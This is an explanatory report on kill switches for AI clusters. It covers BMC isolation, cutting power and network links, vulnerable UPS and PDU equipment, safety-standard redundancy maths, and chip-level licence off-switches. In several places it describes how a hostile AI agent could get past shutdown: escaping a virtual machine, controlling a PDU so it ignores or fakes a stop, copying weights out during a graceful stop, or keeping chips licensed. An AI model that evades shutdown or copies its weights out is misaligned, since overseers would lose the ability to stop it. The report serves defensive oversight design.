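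Operators can restrict the internal link between a server and its BMC. Some BMCs let them turn the link off or require a password for commands from the server. This is less convenient for administrators, who use the link to read temperatures, install updates and regain access when they have lost the BMC's password. For a server that runs AI agents, operators can accept the inconvenience and move those tasks to the management network.

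Running the agent inside a virtual machine adds another barrier. The agent can then have administrator rights over its simulated computer without seeing the real machine's link to the BMC. To reach the link, it would first have to break out of the virtual machine. Operators should not rely on that barrier alone, because OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026.

The BMC also needs its own network port. If it shares one with the server, software on the server may be able to see or disrupt the BMC's traffic. After a suspected attack, the operator should restore the BMC's firmware through the root of trust, not through a program on the server, because the attacker may control that program.

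### Flaws that pass every check

The MegaRAC login bypass was a flaw in AMI's own firmware. A server running that firmware could have passed its signature check and accurately reported its software while still letting an attacker take control. Signature checks block code from other sources but don't fix the manufacturer's mistakes. Patching fixes them, and attestation helps by showing which servers still need the patch.

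Attestation also usually describes the firmware as it was when the device started. An intruder who exploits a running BMC may change only its working memory, so the stored firmware still matches the approved version. The NIST draft requires a check before firmware runs and leaves later checks optional. Operators can clear such changes by restarting the BMC, which reloads the stored firmware and usually doesn't require stopping the server. But the intruder can return through the same flaw until somebody fixes it.

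The root of trust can contain errors too, and these are the hardest to find. Part of Regenscheid's definition of a root of trust is that "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Intel (2026) says that AMD reported seven times as many vulnerabilities in its root-of-trust firmware as Intel did between 2023 and 2025. Intel is a competitor, and AMD's higher count may partly mean that it looks harder or discloses more. Still, the reports show that such firmware has flaws that need fixing.

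Outside testing is the best available answer. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how a German laboratory opened OpenTitan chips, attacked them with lasers and electromagnetic pulses to cause errors, and checked whether their physical signals leaked secrets. The work led to several hardening measures, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. Google and lowRISC, which develop OpenTitan, took part in the evaluation, but the test tools are public, so other laboratories can repeat the experiments.

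Wide use of one root-of-trust design also creates a risk of common-cause failure, because an error that every expert missed would affect chips from several manufacturers. Bryankel argues that a common root of trust lets companies concentrate their effort on making it secure. This is probably right for ordinary flaws, since many experts will examine the same design.

The best protection against unknown flaws is a second way to stop the server that shares as little as possible with the BMC. If each channel independently fails once in 100 attempts, both would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If both also depend on a login gateway that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the combined failure rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. The second channel therefore needs its own network, passwords and supplier, and the operator has to test it separately.

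The operator can also decide in advance when to use the second channel. For example, if a server's outlet meter still shows a normal load 60 seconds after the BMC received a power-off order, the second channel could cut power to that outlet, shutting the server down even if the BMC is fully compromised.

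## Can cutting power or network links stop an AI cluster reliably?

Cutting the power to a server stops it whatever software it is running. Stopping a whole cluster this way is harder, partly because engineers design data centres to survive a loss of power and partly because the same AI model may also be running somewhere else.

### The path from the grid to a server

Electricity usually enters a data centre through transformers and switchgear (cabinets of large breakers that can isolate whole parts of the building). It then passes through uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs). When the grid fails, a UPS switches to its battery, which keeps servers running or gives them time to shut down safely, as the security company Claroty explains in *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers*. The batteries typically last a few minutes, long enough for the site's generators to start. From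 the UPSs, power goes through distribution panels to the racks, where power distribution units (PDUs), essentially industrial power strips, supply the servers.

An operator can cut power at any point between the grid and the racks, but after a cut at the grid connection, the servers keep running on backup batteries and then generators until the fuel runs out, unless someone shuts those down too. A breaker between the UPSs and the racks is a much better place to cut. Many server rooms have an emergency power-off button that opens the circuit there, mainly to protect firefighters and electricians. But some racks now contain their own batteries, which would keep the servers running briefly after the breaker opened.

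Duplicate wiring also complicates cutting the power. In many large data centres, each server has two power supplies on separate lines, so that it survives the loss of either. Opening only one breaker therefore leaves every server running.

A power distribution unit (PDU) allows the most precise cut, because an operator can use it to stop a single server out of thousands. *The Threat in the Rack* (2025) describes how remote switching of single outlets let administrators restart a frozen server without visiting it. Newer PDUs have their own operating systems and web servers, and an intruder who gets past a PDU's login can also stop individual servers.

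### What a cut leaves running

Cutting power at one site may not stop an AI system that uses several. Scher and Thiergart note that advances in distributed training will let many data centres act as one, so that groups of, say, 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. If one group loses power, the others may be able to continue from the last saved copy of the model. The operator therefore needs a list of every site and a way to cut off each one.

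A finished model is even easier to move. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are data that anyone with access can copy. If they take up one terabyte, copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes. Turning off the original cluster does not stop a copy that is already running on somebody else's machines.

Restricting the network in advance can make copying a model's weights out of the cluster much slower. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of 128 chips fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside, enough for text answers but not for the data that chips exchange during training. They propose this to prevent secret training runs, but it would also hinder theft of the weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying one terabyte would take about nine days. They think operators could probably set up such a network with minor changes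 to existing technology.

In an emergency, an operator can also cut all of a site's outside network links. This destroys no work, so it is easier to justify on uncertain evidence than a power cut. But the agent keeps computing, and large sites usually have several network routes, so staff must cut every one. If the power equipment is controlled over the same network, cutting the links may also block a later command to turn the servers off.

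### What an abrupt cut costs

*The Threat Lurking in Data Centers*, by the security company Trellix, cites Uptime Institute figures showing that 25% of data centre outages cost more than $1 million and another 45% cost between $100,000 and $1 million. These figures cover data centres in general. For a training cluster, the cost depends heavily on when the job last saved its progress, and the power may fail during a save.

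Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* describes the three categories of stop that machine builders use. Category 0 removes the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power, while category 2 leaves the power on after a controlled stop. On an AI cluster, a category 1 stop would give jobs time to save their work, but it would also give a hostile agent time to act. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, the agent could send about 75 gigabytes out of the building in one minute.

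An operator can reduce that risk by cutting the outside links first, giving jobs a minute to save, and then cutting the power whether or not they have finished. Equipment outside the servers has to run the countdown, because an agent might be able to stop a timer on its own machine.

### Flaws in networked power equipment

In March 2022 the security company Armis published three flaws in Smart-UPS, a line of battery units from APC, which is owned by Schneider Electric. Armis' *TLStorm* traces two of them to the encrypted connection between newer units and Schneider Electric's cloud service. APC had built the connection with NanoSSL, a code library whose manual told developers to close a connection after an error, but APC's code ignored some errors and left the connection open. An attacker could therefore pose as Schneider Electric's server or run their own software on the unit. The third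 flaw was that the units accepted new firmware without a valid signature. In its laboratory, Armis used the flaws to remotely make a unit emit smoke.

Armis (2022) said that TLStorm exposed more than 20 million devices, but that was roughly the total number APC had sold. The two connection flaws affected only models with the cloud service. Schneider Electric issued patches, and neither company knew of any attacks. Smart-UPS units also tend to protect single racks or small server rooms, while large data centres generally use much bigger systems.

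Attackers were already getting into such equipment by simpler means. On 29 March 2022, three weeks after Armis's announcement, CISA's *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices* warned that attackers had gained access to various internet-connected UPSs, often through unchanged factory passwords. CISA did not say what the attackers did with that access. It noted that IT staff, building operations, maintenance teams or an outside contractor might be responsible for a UPS, so each group can easily assume that another is looking after it. According to Armis, attackers also hacked UPS devices during the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid.

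In 2023 Trellix reported four flaws in CyberPower's PowerPanel Enterprise, a program for managing data centre equipment, and five in Dataprobe's iBoot power distribution unit (PDU). They included built-in passwords and ways to bypass the login. An attacker who combined them could gain full access and turn off the connected devices. Both makers released fixes, and Trellix found no malicious use of the flaws. In 2021 Censys had found more than 750 iBoot units reachable from the internet, but customers also use these units for digital signs and remote sites, so the count is poor evidence of how many AI clusters are exposed.

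CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* (2025) describes two flaws in network cards for Vertiv's UPSs, each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. One lets an attacker bypass the login, and the other is a memory error that could let an attacker run their own code. Vertiv fixed both, and CISA knew of no attacks when it published the advisory that May. Claroty, which found the flaws, got past the login on a real card. It warns that an intruder could order the UPS to cut power to every device it supplies. However, Claroty had no UPS to test with the card, so the shutdown of a whole facility is an inference from the card's functions.

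Claroty also found severe flaws in a Trane controller for heating and cooling systems. SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers* lists the controller among products used in data centres. Servers slow down or turn off when they overheat, so an attacker who stopped the cooling could force a shutdown without touching the power supply.

These companies sell security products and mostly warn about unwanted shutdowns. For a kill switch, failing to shut down matters just as much. An intruder with full control of a PDU could make it ignore a command to turn an outlet off, or report the outlet as off when it was still on.

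### A breaker on a wire

An operator opens a networked breaker by sending a message that software has to receive, check and carry out. A hardwired breaker has a dedicated wire from a button to the mechanism that opens it. An intruder on the network or an AI agent can reach that wire only through somebody in the building.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, favours wiring shutdown signals directly. Its *Control systems* warns that digitally addressed motor controls can fail in ways that are hard to predict, and says a shutdown signal can normally act directly on the final contactor, the heavy switch that carries the current. HSE was writing about accidents, at a time when digital communication in safety systems was still new, but the advice is even more relevant to equipment that somebody may attack.

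A hardwired cutoff is less convenient, however. An operator with ten sites needs a button and a trusted person at each one, day and night. Running a separate wire to each of 10,000 servers would be impractical, so a hardwired cutoff will usually stop a whole row or room. The operator can use networked outlets to stop single servers and keep the hardwired breakers for when the network has failed or an attacker controls it.

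Some breakers accept commands from both a hardwired button and the network. The button then offers independent protection only if no network command can close the breaker while the button is holding it open.

### Rules from industrial safety

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. IEC (2022), which publishes it, lists emergency shut-down systems among typical examples of these systems. ISO 13850 covers emergency stops on machinery, and IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines. Data centre operators can borrow principles from these standards, although none of them was written for stopping AI models.

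A safety device should go to its safe state when it loses its signal. HSE recommends switches and valves that move to the stopped position if their signal or power fails. Whether a breaker follows this principle depends on how it is triggered. A shunt trip opens the breaker when it receives current, so cutting its wire disables the shutdown button, possibly without anyone noticing. An undervoltage release opens the breaker when its current stops, so a cut wire shuts the servers down at once.

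An operator who fears outages has good reason to prefer the shunt trip. That choice is less dangerous with the circuits HSE describes, which monitor their own wiring and raise an alarm when it breaks. Loss of signal should lead to a shutdown only where being off is safe, which is usually true of a research cluster but not necessarily of a service that a hospital relies on. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), the British nuclear regulator's guidance for its inspectors, warns that safety systems can create new hazards by acting at the wrong time.

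The safety system should also be separate from the ordinary controls, a rule that the refinery in the Triton attack followed only nominally. ONR gives no credit to a safety system if the fault it guards against could also disable it, unless the plant's owner can show that this won't happen. By that standard, a stop order sent through the cluster's scheduler would get no credit as protection against an agent that may control the scheduler. ONR normally assumes that a safety system that shares components with another system will fail about once in ten attempts. The assumed failure rate for a BMC would be at least as high, because it has many functions besides turning servers off.

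Finally, restarting should take a deliberate act. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires an emergency stop to override every other function and stay in force until a person resets it by hand. The reset must not start the machine. ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* quotes the same rule from IEC 60204-1, which says a reset only permits restarting. The switch maker IDEC explains that ISO 13850 also requires a machine's instructions to tell users to find out why somebody pressed the button before they release it.

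Data centre operators often set servers to start automatically when power returns, and schedulers restart lost jobs. Restoring power after an emergency cut could therefore restart an agent before anyone has examined it. The breaker needs a latch that no network command can release, and the servers should be set to stay off when power returns. IDEC describes factory switches that each worker locks with their own padlock, so nobody can restart the machine until everyone has removed theirs. A data centre's operations and security teams could each padlock the breaker in the same way. They would also need to keep logs on other machines, because cutting the power erases the servers' working memory.

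Data centres have the most trouble following the ISO rule that one person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action, without having to consider its effects. Few people would turn off a 100-megawatt site as quickly as they would press a factory stop button, which stops only a small part of the plant. Giving each room or row its own button makes the decision easier, provided the staff know which one to press.

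### How many channels, and how many must agree?

Suppose an operator can cut a row's power through a networked breaker or a hardwired one. Each channel has a 0.01 probability of failing when somebody orders a stop, and the same probability of wrongly stopping the row over some period.

Suppose each channel has a 0.01 probability of failing to cut the power when it should and a 0.01 probability of cutting it when it shouldn't, and that channels err independently. If either of two channels can cut the power (one-out-of-two), a stop fails only when both channels fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. But a mistake by either channel causes a wrongful stop, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. If both channels must act together (two-out-of-two), the probability of a failed stop rises to 0.0199 and that of a wrongful stop falls to 0.0001. With three channels, any two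 of which can cut the power, either kind of error requires at least two channels to go wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003.

| Arrangement | Fails to stop | Stops wrongly | Fails to stop if 10% of failures are common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.0011 |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 0.0189 |
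| Two-out-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |

Duplicate power lines create an unintended two-out-of-two arrangement. If the operator has to open one breaker on each line, the stop fails when either breaker sticks. The probability of that is 0.0199 if each breaker independently has a 1% chance of sticking. Giving each breaker a second, independent way to open would reduce it to about 0.0002.

The table's last column allows for common-cause failures. The beta factor is the estimated share of a channel's failures that would also affect the other channels. With a beta factor of 10%, each channel has a probability of 0.001 of failing together with the others and 0.009 of failing alone. A one-out-of-two system then fails with a probability of about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.0011, which is eleven times the 0.0001 for fully independent channels. Adding a third channel of the same kind hardly helps,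 because the 0.001 probability of a shared failure remains.

Because of this problem, ONR inspectors do not normally accept a claim of better than one failure in 10,000 attempts for safety systems that all use the same technology. A plant owner who claims better than one in 1,000 has to justify not using different technologies.

A beta factor describes accidents, but an attacker who finds one flaw shared by both channels removes all the benefit of having the second. Products from different makers can share the same mistake. After TLStorm, Armis looked for the same misuse of NanoSSL elsewhere and found it in Aruba and Avaya network switches, where it could let an attacker take full control. Before the patches, an operator who relied on an APC unit to cut the power and an Aruba switch to cut the network could have had related flaws in both. An attacker would still have needed a separate method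 for each product, but knowledge of one would have helped with the other.

The arrangement also affects how many channels an attacker must capture. In a one-out-of-two system, an attacker can force a stop with one channel but needs both to block a stop. A two-out-of-two system reverses this. In a two-out-of-three system, an attacker needs two channels for either purpose, which is an advantage if the three have little in common.

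These calculations leave out the person who orders the stop. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional training and design. If the operator fails one time in ten, reducing the equipment's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the overall probability of failure only from 0.109 to about 0.1. Once two good channels are in place, practising the decision to stop would improve reliability more than adding a third channel.

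### How often should somebody test the switch?

An emergency breaker can stick without anyone knowing, because it normally stays closed. Suppose a channel develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years on average. With yearly tests, a fault stays hidden for an average of half a year, so the average probability that the channel is faulty is about 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. Monthly tests reduce the average hidden time to about two weeks and the probability to about 0.0008.

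If staff test each channel once a year, both channels are less likely to be faulty at the same time when the tests are six months apart. Testing both on the same day lets the risk of a hidden fault build up in both at once. The average probability that both are faulty is then about 0.00013, somewhat more than the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the two channels' average probabilities of being faulty. Testing them six months apart lowers it to about 0.00008 with the same number of tests. It also makes a technician less likely to repeat one mistake on both channels.

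HSE's rule of thumb for systems that rarely have to act is to test them about ten times as often as they fail and ten times as often as they are needed. An operator who expects one emergency a year would therefore test about every five weeks.

A useful test has to open the real breaker. HSE says the parts that physically carry out a shutdown are often the least reliable, and it advises testing the whole chain under the conditions of a real stop. Moving a part slightly during normal operation can reveal some faults, but HSE does not count that as a full test. Duplicate power lines make testing easier because staff can open one breaker while the servers run on the other line. Staff still need to open both breakers together occasionally, perhaps for one row of servers at a time during maintenance, to confirm that the servers stop.

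Even frequent tests may miss tampering. An intruder who alters the software in a networked power distribution unit (PDU) can make it pass every test and block only the real shutdown order. Somebody would have to physically reach a hardwired breaker between the last test and the emergency to do the same.

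## How would an off-switch built into an AI chip work?

A hardwired breaker stops only the chips in its own building, and only if somebody there is willing to use it. An off-switch inside the chip could also stop stolen chips, or a cluster whose owner ignores an order to shut it down.

Because a chip's owner could block an order to stop, the main designs rely on operating licences. Depending on the design, the licence could be checked in the firmware of existing chips, in a second processor sealed into an enclosure with the AI chip, or in thousands of small circuits spread through the AI chip itself.

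### Licences checked by firmware

Two reports from January 2024, one by the American research organisation RAND, proposed "offline licensing" for AI chips. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can obtain licences elsewhere and load them by hand. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out a minimal version that a chip maker could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update.

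In this version, a licence is a small signed file. It contains one chip's identification number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance counted in clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second.

When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, the firmware looks for a stored licence. It accepts the licence only if the signature is valid, the chip number matches and the licence's serial number is higher than any used before. It then records the serial number, adds the licence's allowance to a meter and lets the chip run. The meter counts down with each cycle, and at zero the chip stops computing until it has another licence.

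*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes other things a meter could count, such as energy, data transfers or arithmetic operations. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. Many chips probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering.

Under RAND's scheme, a chip whose licence had expired would slow to 1% of its normal performance rather than shut down, according to Ansari. Intel already sells licences that unlock some processor features. A cluster of 100,000 chips with expired licences would have the capacity of 1,000 normal chips. That would rule out a very large training run, but it might not stop an AI agent, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training one.

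The firmware has to record which licences it has used, in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. The best candidate on existing chips is a set of microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If a chip had 100, used one for each licence and stayed in service for five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. A regulator who stopped issuing licences might wait up to 18 days for the chip to halt.

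Owners could make the wait longer by saving up unused licences. The paper suggests issuing new ones only after the chip attests that it has used the old ones. It also describes an alternative that ties each licence to a nonce, so that the chip needs no permanent record of old licences and the owner cannot collect new ones far in advance.

The main attraction of a firmware licence is that it could be introduced quickly. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot and protection against reinstalling old firmware, so Petrie inferred that the chip already had the necessary security features. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, so chips could have the system within a year. These were rough guesses, made without access to the chips' internal designs.

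Chips already in use would get the switch only if their owners installed the firmware update, and few would choose to restrict hardware they had paid for. Governments could require the update, or chip makers could make it a condition of the warranty. The update would also have to block older firmware permanently, or an owner could go back to a version without the licence check.

This arrangement depends on secure boot. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that fault injection can make some chips accept unsigned firmware, and a chip running its owner's firmware would not enforce the licence rule. A firmware licence is therefore more useful against owners who want to avoid paperwork than against owners with a hardware laboratory.

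### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG. It adds a "guarantee processor" that all data and instructions must pass through on their way into or out of the AI chip. This processor can therefore block the chip when a licence expires. It could also enforce more detailed rules, such as a limit on how much computation goes into training one model.

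The guarantee processor would also block the chip if the owner failed to install regular firmware updates, for example every three months. On its own this would be a very slow kill switch, since an owner who refused the next update could keep running the chip for up to three months. The authorities could shorten the interval, but that change would presumably also arrive in an update, which the owner could put off installing. Stopping the chip faster would therefore require licences that expire quickly from the start.

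An enclosure around both chips protects them from physical attack. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the project, suggests surrounding them with a mesh of fine conductors. Drilling or cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, which sensors detect. A battery keeps the sensors working when the machine is unplugged. If they detect an intrusion, the system erases the secret keys and can permanently ruin the AI chip by blowing fuses throughout it.

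Companies already sell enclosures of this kind for small cryptographic processors, but AI chips give off much more heat. The interim report gives the example of a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres. With two centimetres of copper between the chip and the outside, the chip would be about 42°C hotter than the outer surface. If that surface were at 20°C, the chip would reach 62°C, which is acceptable. A chip of the same size that used twice as much power would reach about 105°C, so hotter chips would need better cooling, such as liquid circulating inside the enclosure.

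The mechanism that ruins the chip is itself a kill switch, and the damage cannot be reversed. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep it separate from the guarantee processor, so that an attacker could not trigger it remotely and destroy thousands of chips. False alarms would still destroy some. If each chip had its own enclosure, and each enclosure had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in a year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 100 a year. AI chips also break down often, and technicians could not simply open the enclosure to repair one.

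To limit the harm from a wrongful stop, a chip without a licence could fall back to a "baseline ruleset" that always permits certain work. It might permit any job on a small cluster, or a particular model that the authorities had approved as safe. This would protect owners from an authority that abused its power. But it would weaken the switch, because the authorities could not use it against a model they had irrevocably approved and later found to be dangerous. Any loophole in the baseline rules could also last as long as the chip, since nobody could reliably force owners to update the rules.

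Ansari thinks one enclosure is easier to strengthen than circuits spread across a chip, but notes that the guarantee processor becomes a single point of failure. Nobody has published figures for how much this processor would slow the AI chip. Because the processor is separate, a thief who intercepted AI chips before a factory added their guarantee processors would have unrestricted chips, unless the maker had designed each chip to work only with its own processor.

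### Thousands of switches inside one chip

Petrie's 2025 design avoids a single point of failure by putting thousands of independent security blocks inside the chip. Each block is a dead-man's switch that halts the small piece of ordinary circuitry it controls when its usage allowance reaches zero. To renew the allowance, the block issues a nonce, a 128-bit number from a ring oscillator (a loop of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably). A small controller on the chip collects the nonces, and the owner sends them to the authoriser, which signs a separate licence for each one. If a licence is validly signed for a block's nonce, the block tops up its allowance.

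The controller and the connection to the authoriser don't have to be secure against forgery. If an attacker altered a nonce or a licence in transit, the block would reject the resulting licence. The attacker could still force a stop by blocking the messages.

A block can control very simple circuitry, as long as the chip needs that circuitry to work properly. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends data left or right according to the first digit of its address. A block could also control part of the circuits that add numbers. Designers would choose places where a short delay does not slow the chip. They would also put the block's security transistors right next to the ones it controls, so that anyone trying to cut out the block would risk breaking the chip.

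Most of the transistors in each block are used to check signatures. A compact circuit for the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a widely used signature method, needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator adds about 70 transistors, and the paper rounds the total for the block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

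Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers had added protection against fault injection and against side-channel attacks, which work out a secret from a circuit's timing, power use or radio emissions. Side-channel attacks are hardly a concern for the main design, because a block that only checks signatures has no secret to leak. Protection against faults would still take up space, but even if each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would account for only 2.5% of the chip, so their size is unlikely to decide whether the idea works.

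The public key is built into the chip's circuitry at the factory, so nobody can use software to replace it with their own. But the authoriser cannot replace it either, so a stolen private key would remain useful to the thief for as long as the chips work. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit how many chips one theft would affect.

He also sketches blocks that avoid each of the main design's assumptions. The first is that the random numbers are really random, which is hard to verify. A block could instead build each nonce from its own identification number and a counter that only goes up. It would store the counter in antifuses, tiny connections that a chip can make once and never undo. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses.

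Another kind of block avoids public-key signatures, which a future quantum computer might be able to forge. It shares a secret key with the authoriser and uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common cipher, to check licences. This brings back the risk that someone will extract the key from the chip, so each block should have a different key.

The last variant uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each nonce specifies 50 of these bits, and a valid licence must contain their values. One hundred licences, enough for more than five years of monthly renewals, would reveal at most half of the secret. An attacker who had recorded them all would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new licence, which takes around 33 million attempts. Petrie calculates that this would take about a year if the block allowed one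 attempt a second. With monthly renewal, these blocks would take up to a month to stop the chip, so they are better suited to backing up the faster blocks than to replacing them.

### How long should a licence last?

As with any dead-man's switch, the reserve that keeps a chip running through a network outage also delays a deliberate stop. Renewing licences more often does not remove this delay. Suppose a chip can store enough allowance to run at full speed for three days and tops it up every 12 hours. It will always have between 60 and 72 hours left, so it can survive any outage shorter than 60 hours. But if the authoriser decides to stop it, it will keep running for 60 to 72 hours.

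The delay can be even longer if the allowance counts operations, as in the security blocks. A chip that is busy only a tenth of the time would take 30 days to use up a three-day allowance. Counting clock cycles largely avoids this extra delay, as long as the clock keeps running while the chip is idle.

These delays make chip licences a poor first response to an AI agent that is attacking other systems, since a scheduler or a breaker can act within seconds or minutes. Someone must also decide to stop renewing the licences. Most owners would automate their renewal requests, so the chips running an undetected agent would keep receiving licences.

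Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences a day for every block. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 signatures a second. With 10,000 blocks in each chip it would be about 230,000 a second. (He uses these assumptions to show that a random nonce will almost certainly never repeat. They give 3.65 trillion licences over five years, a tenth of the figure in his paper, but the chance of a repeat is negligible either way.)

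Restarts would cause the heaviest load, because every block's allowance returns to zero when the power goes off. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 100 million new licences after a power cut. An authoriser that could make 23,000 signatures a second would take about 72 minutes to issue them, even if it served nobody else. It would therefore need plenty of spare capacity so that a short power cut didn't cause a long outage. The authoriser could also cover many nonces with one signature, but each block would then need extra circuitry to check that its nonce was among them.

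Because the nonces are random and the blocks in the main design have no secret to sign them with, the authoriser apparently cannot tell which chip a nonce came from. A company with permission to run 10,000 chips could pass some of its licences to smuggled chips, as long as it left the same number of its own chips idle. The authoriser can limit how many chips a company runs, but it would need inspections or another form of identification to stop one cluster while leaving the company's others running.

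The nonces also have to leave the data centre. A thousand nonces per chip take up only 16 kilobytes, but Petrie concedes that sending them out may still worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected from outside networks for security, since malicious software might use the channel to smuggle out information.

### Does having thousands of blocks favour the defender?

In computer security, a defender usually has to stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, because the attacker has to defeat every block without damaging the chip. The table shows how many chips an attacker would unlock, assuming that each block is an independent obstacle and that one block left working is enough to make the chip useless.

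| Attacker's success rate per block | Chips unlocked, 1,000 blocks each | Chips unlocked, 10,000 blocks each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 90% |

Even a very skilled attacker, with a 99.9% chance of defeating each block, would unlock a 1,000-block chip only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). This supports the argument, although 37% may be enough for a thief, who would get about 3,700 working chips from 10,000 stolen ones.

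The result also depends on what happens when an attempt fails. If each attempt on a block succeeds half the time and a failure does no harm, ten attempts will defeat the block with a probability of 99.9%. Twenty attempts per block raise this to 99.9999%, enough to defeat every block on nearly any 1,000-block chip. Redundancy therefore helps most when a failed attempt damages or disables the block. This is why security transistors are placed close to essential ones, and why detectors are added that cancel the block's allowance when they sense fault injection.

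Defeating the blocks would also take time. If each block took a minute, a 1,000-block chip would take nearly 17 hours. Ten thousand such chips would take 19 years on one machine, or a year on 19 machines. Petrie mainly has in mind a secret project with a budget of a billion dollars, which might well afford 19 machines if it had a method this fast. Ansari thinks that physically altering thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a state. Whether it is plausible depends on how long each block takes to defeat, which nobody can measure until a chip with such blocks exists.

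An attacker might also be able to use the chip without defeating every block. If an attack succeeds on 99.9% of blocks, a 1,000-block chip has on average one block still working. If the attacker could arrange the computation to avoid the part of the chip that this block controls, the chip would be usable. Petrie proposes checking the chip's layout to make sure that several blocks guard every path through it.

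The most serious objection is that identical blocks are not really independent. A mistake in the circuit that checks signatures would be in every copy, so an attacker who found it could open all 10,000 blocks in the same way. The 2025 paper recommends mixing several designs in one chip because of this risk, known as common-cause failure.

Mixing designs, like adding any other kind of switch, makes the off-switch harder to defeat but more likely to stop the chip by mistake. Suppose a chip has four designs with unrelated flaws, and each has a 1% chance of a flaw that lets an attacker defeat it and a 1% chance of a fault that wrongly stops the chip. The chance that all four can be defeated is one in 100 million, but the chance that at least one wrongly stops the chip is almost 4%. One such fault could disable every chip of that model at once, and no firmware update could repair it.

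Individual blocks can also fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly halting, a chip with 1,000 blocks would have about a one-in-1,000 chance of developing a fault each year. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would have about 100 faults a year, or two a week. That is probably tolerable, since large clusters already cope with broken chips. Petrie expects chip designers to control these faults with the methods they use for every other circuit.

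Even very different blocks would share a manufacturer, so someone who tampered with the design files before production could weaken all of them at once. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on finished chips. Inspectors could take apart a sample of chips and compare them with the published design, but they would have to know what every circuit was supposed to do.

### How close are these designs to working?

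In April 2026 Ansari rated off-switches built into AI chips as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Counting from April 2026, they would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034.

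Petrie and Aarne reached a similar range by a different method. They guess that adding new hardware to all leading AI chips would take one to four years. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturers start work. Older chips would still work after that, and people could use them to run finished models.

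| Design | What has to change | Time estimate | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | Firmware of existing chips | Under a year, by Petrie's 2024 estimate | Depends on secure boot |
| Guarantee processor | A new or replaced component, plus an enclosure | Several years for high security | Single point of failure; heat and repairs |
| Security blocks | The chip's own design | Roughly four to eight years until widespread | A flaw that all blocks share |

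FlexHEG aims to have the mechanism ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by the end of the decade. It estimates that hardware built into the chip could not have displaced older chips before the end of 2028, even if manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025. It therefore also considers parts that another company could replace. The most promising is the network interface controller, which connects an AI chip to the rest of the cluster and already handles much of its traffic. A replacement would be quicker to introduce, but easier for an attacker to separate from the chip.

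Some experimental hardware exists. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a FlexHEG proof of concept made from ordinary components for less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend the prototype to meet all their security requirements, so it does not contradict Ansari's rating.

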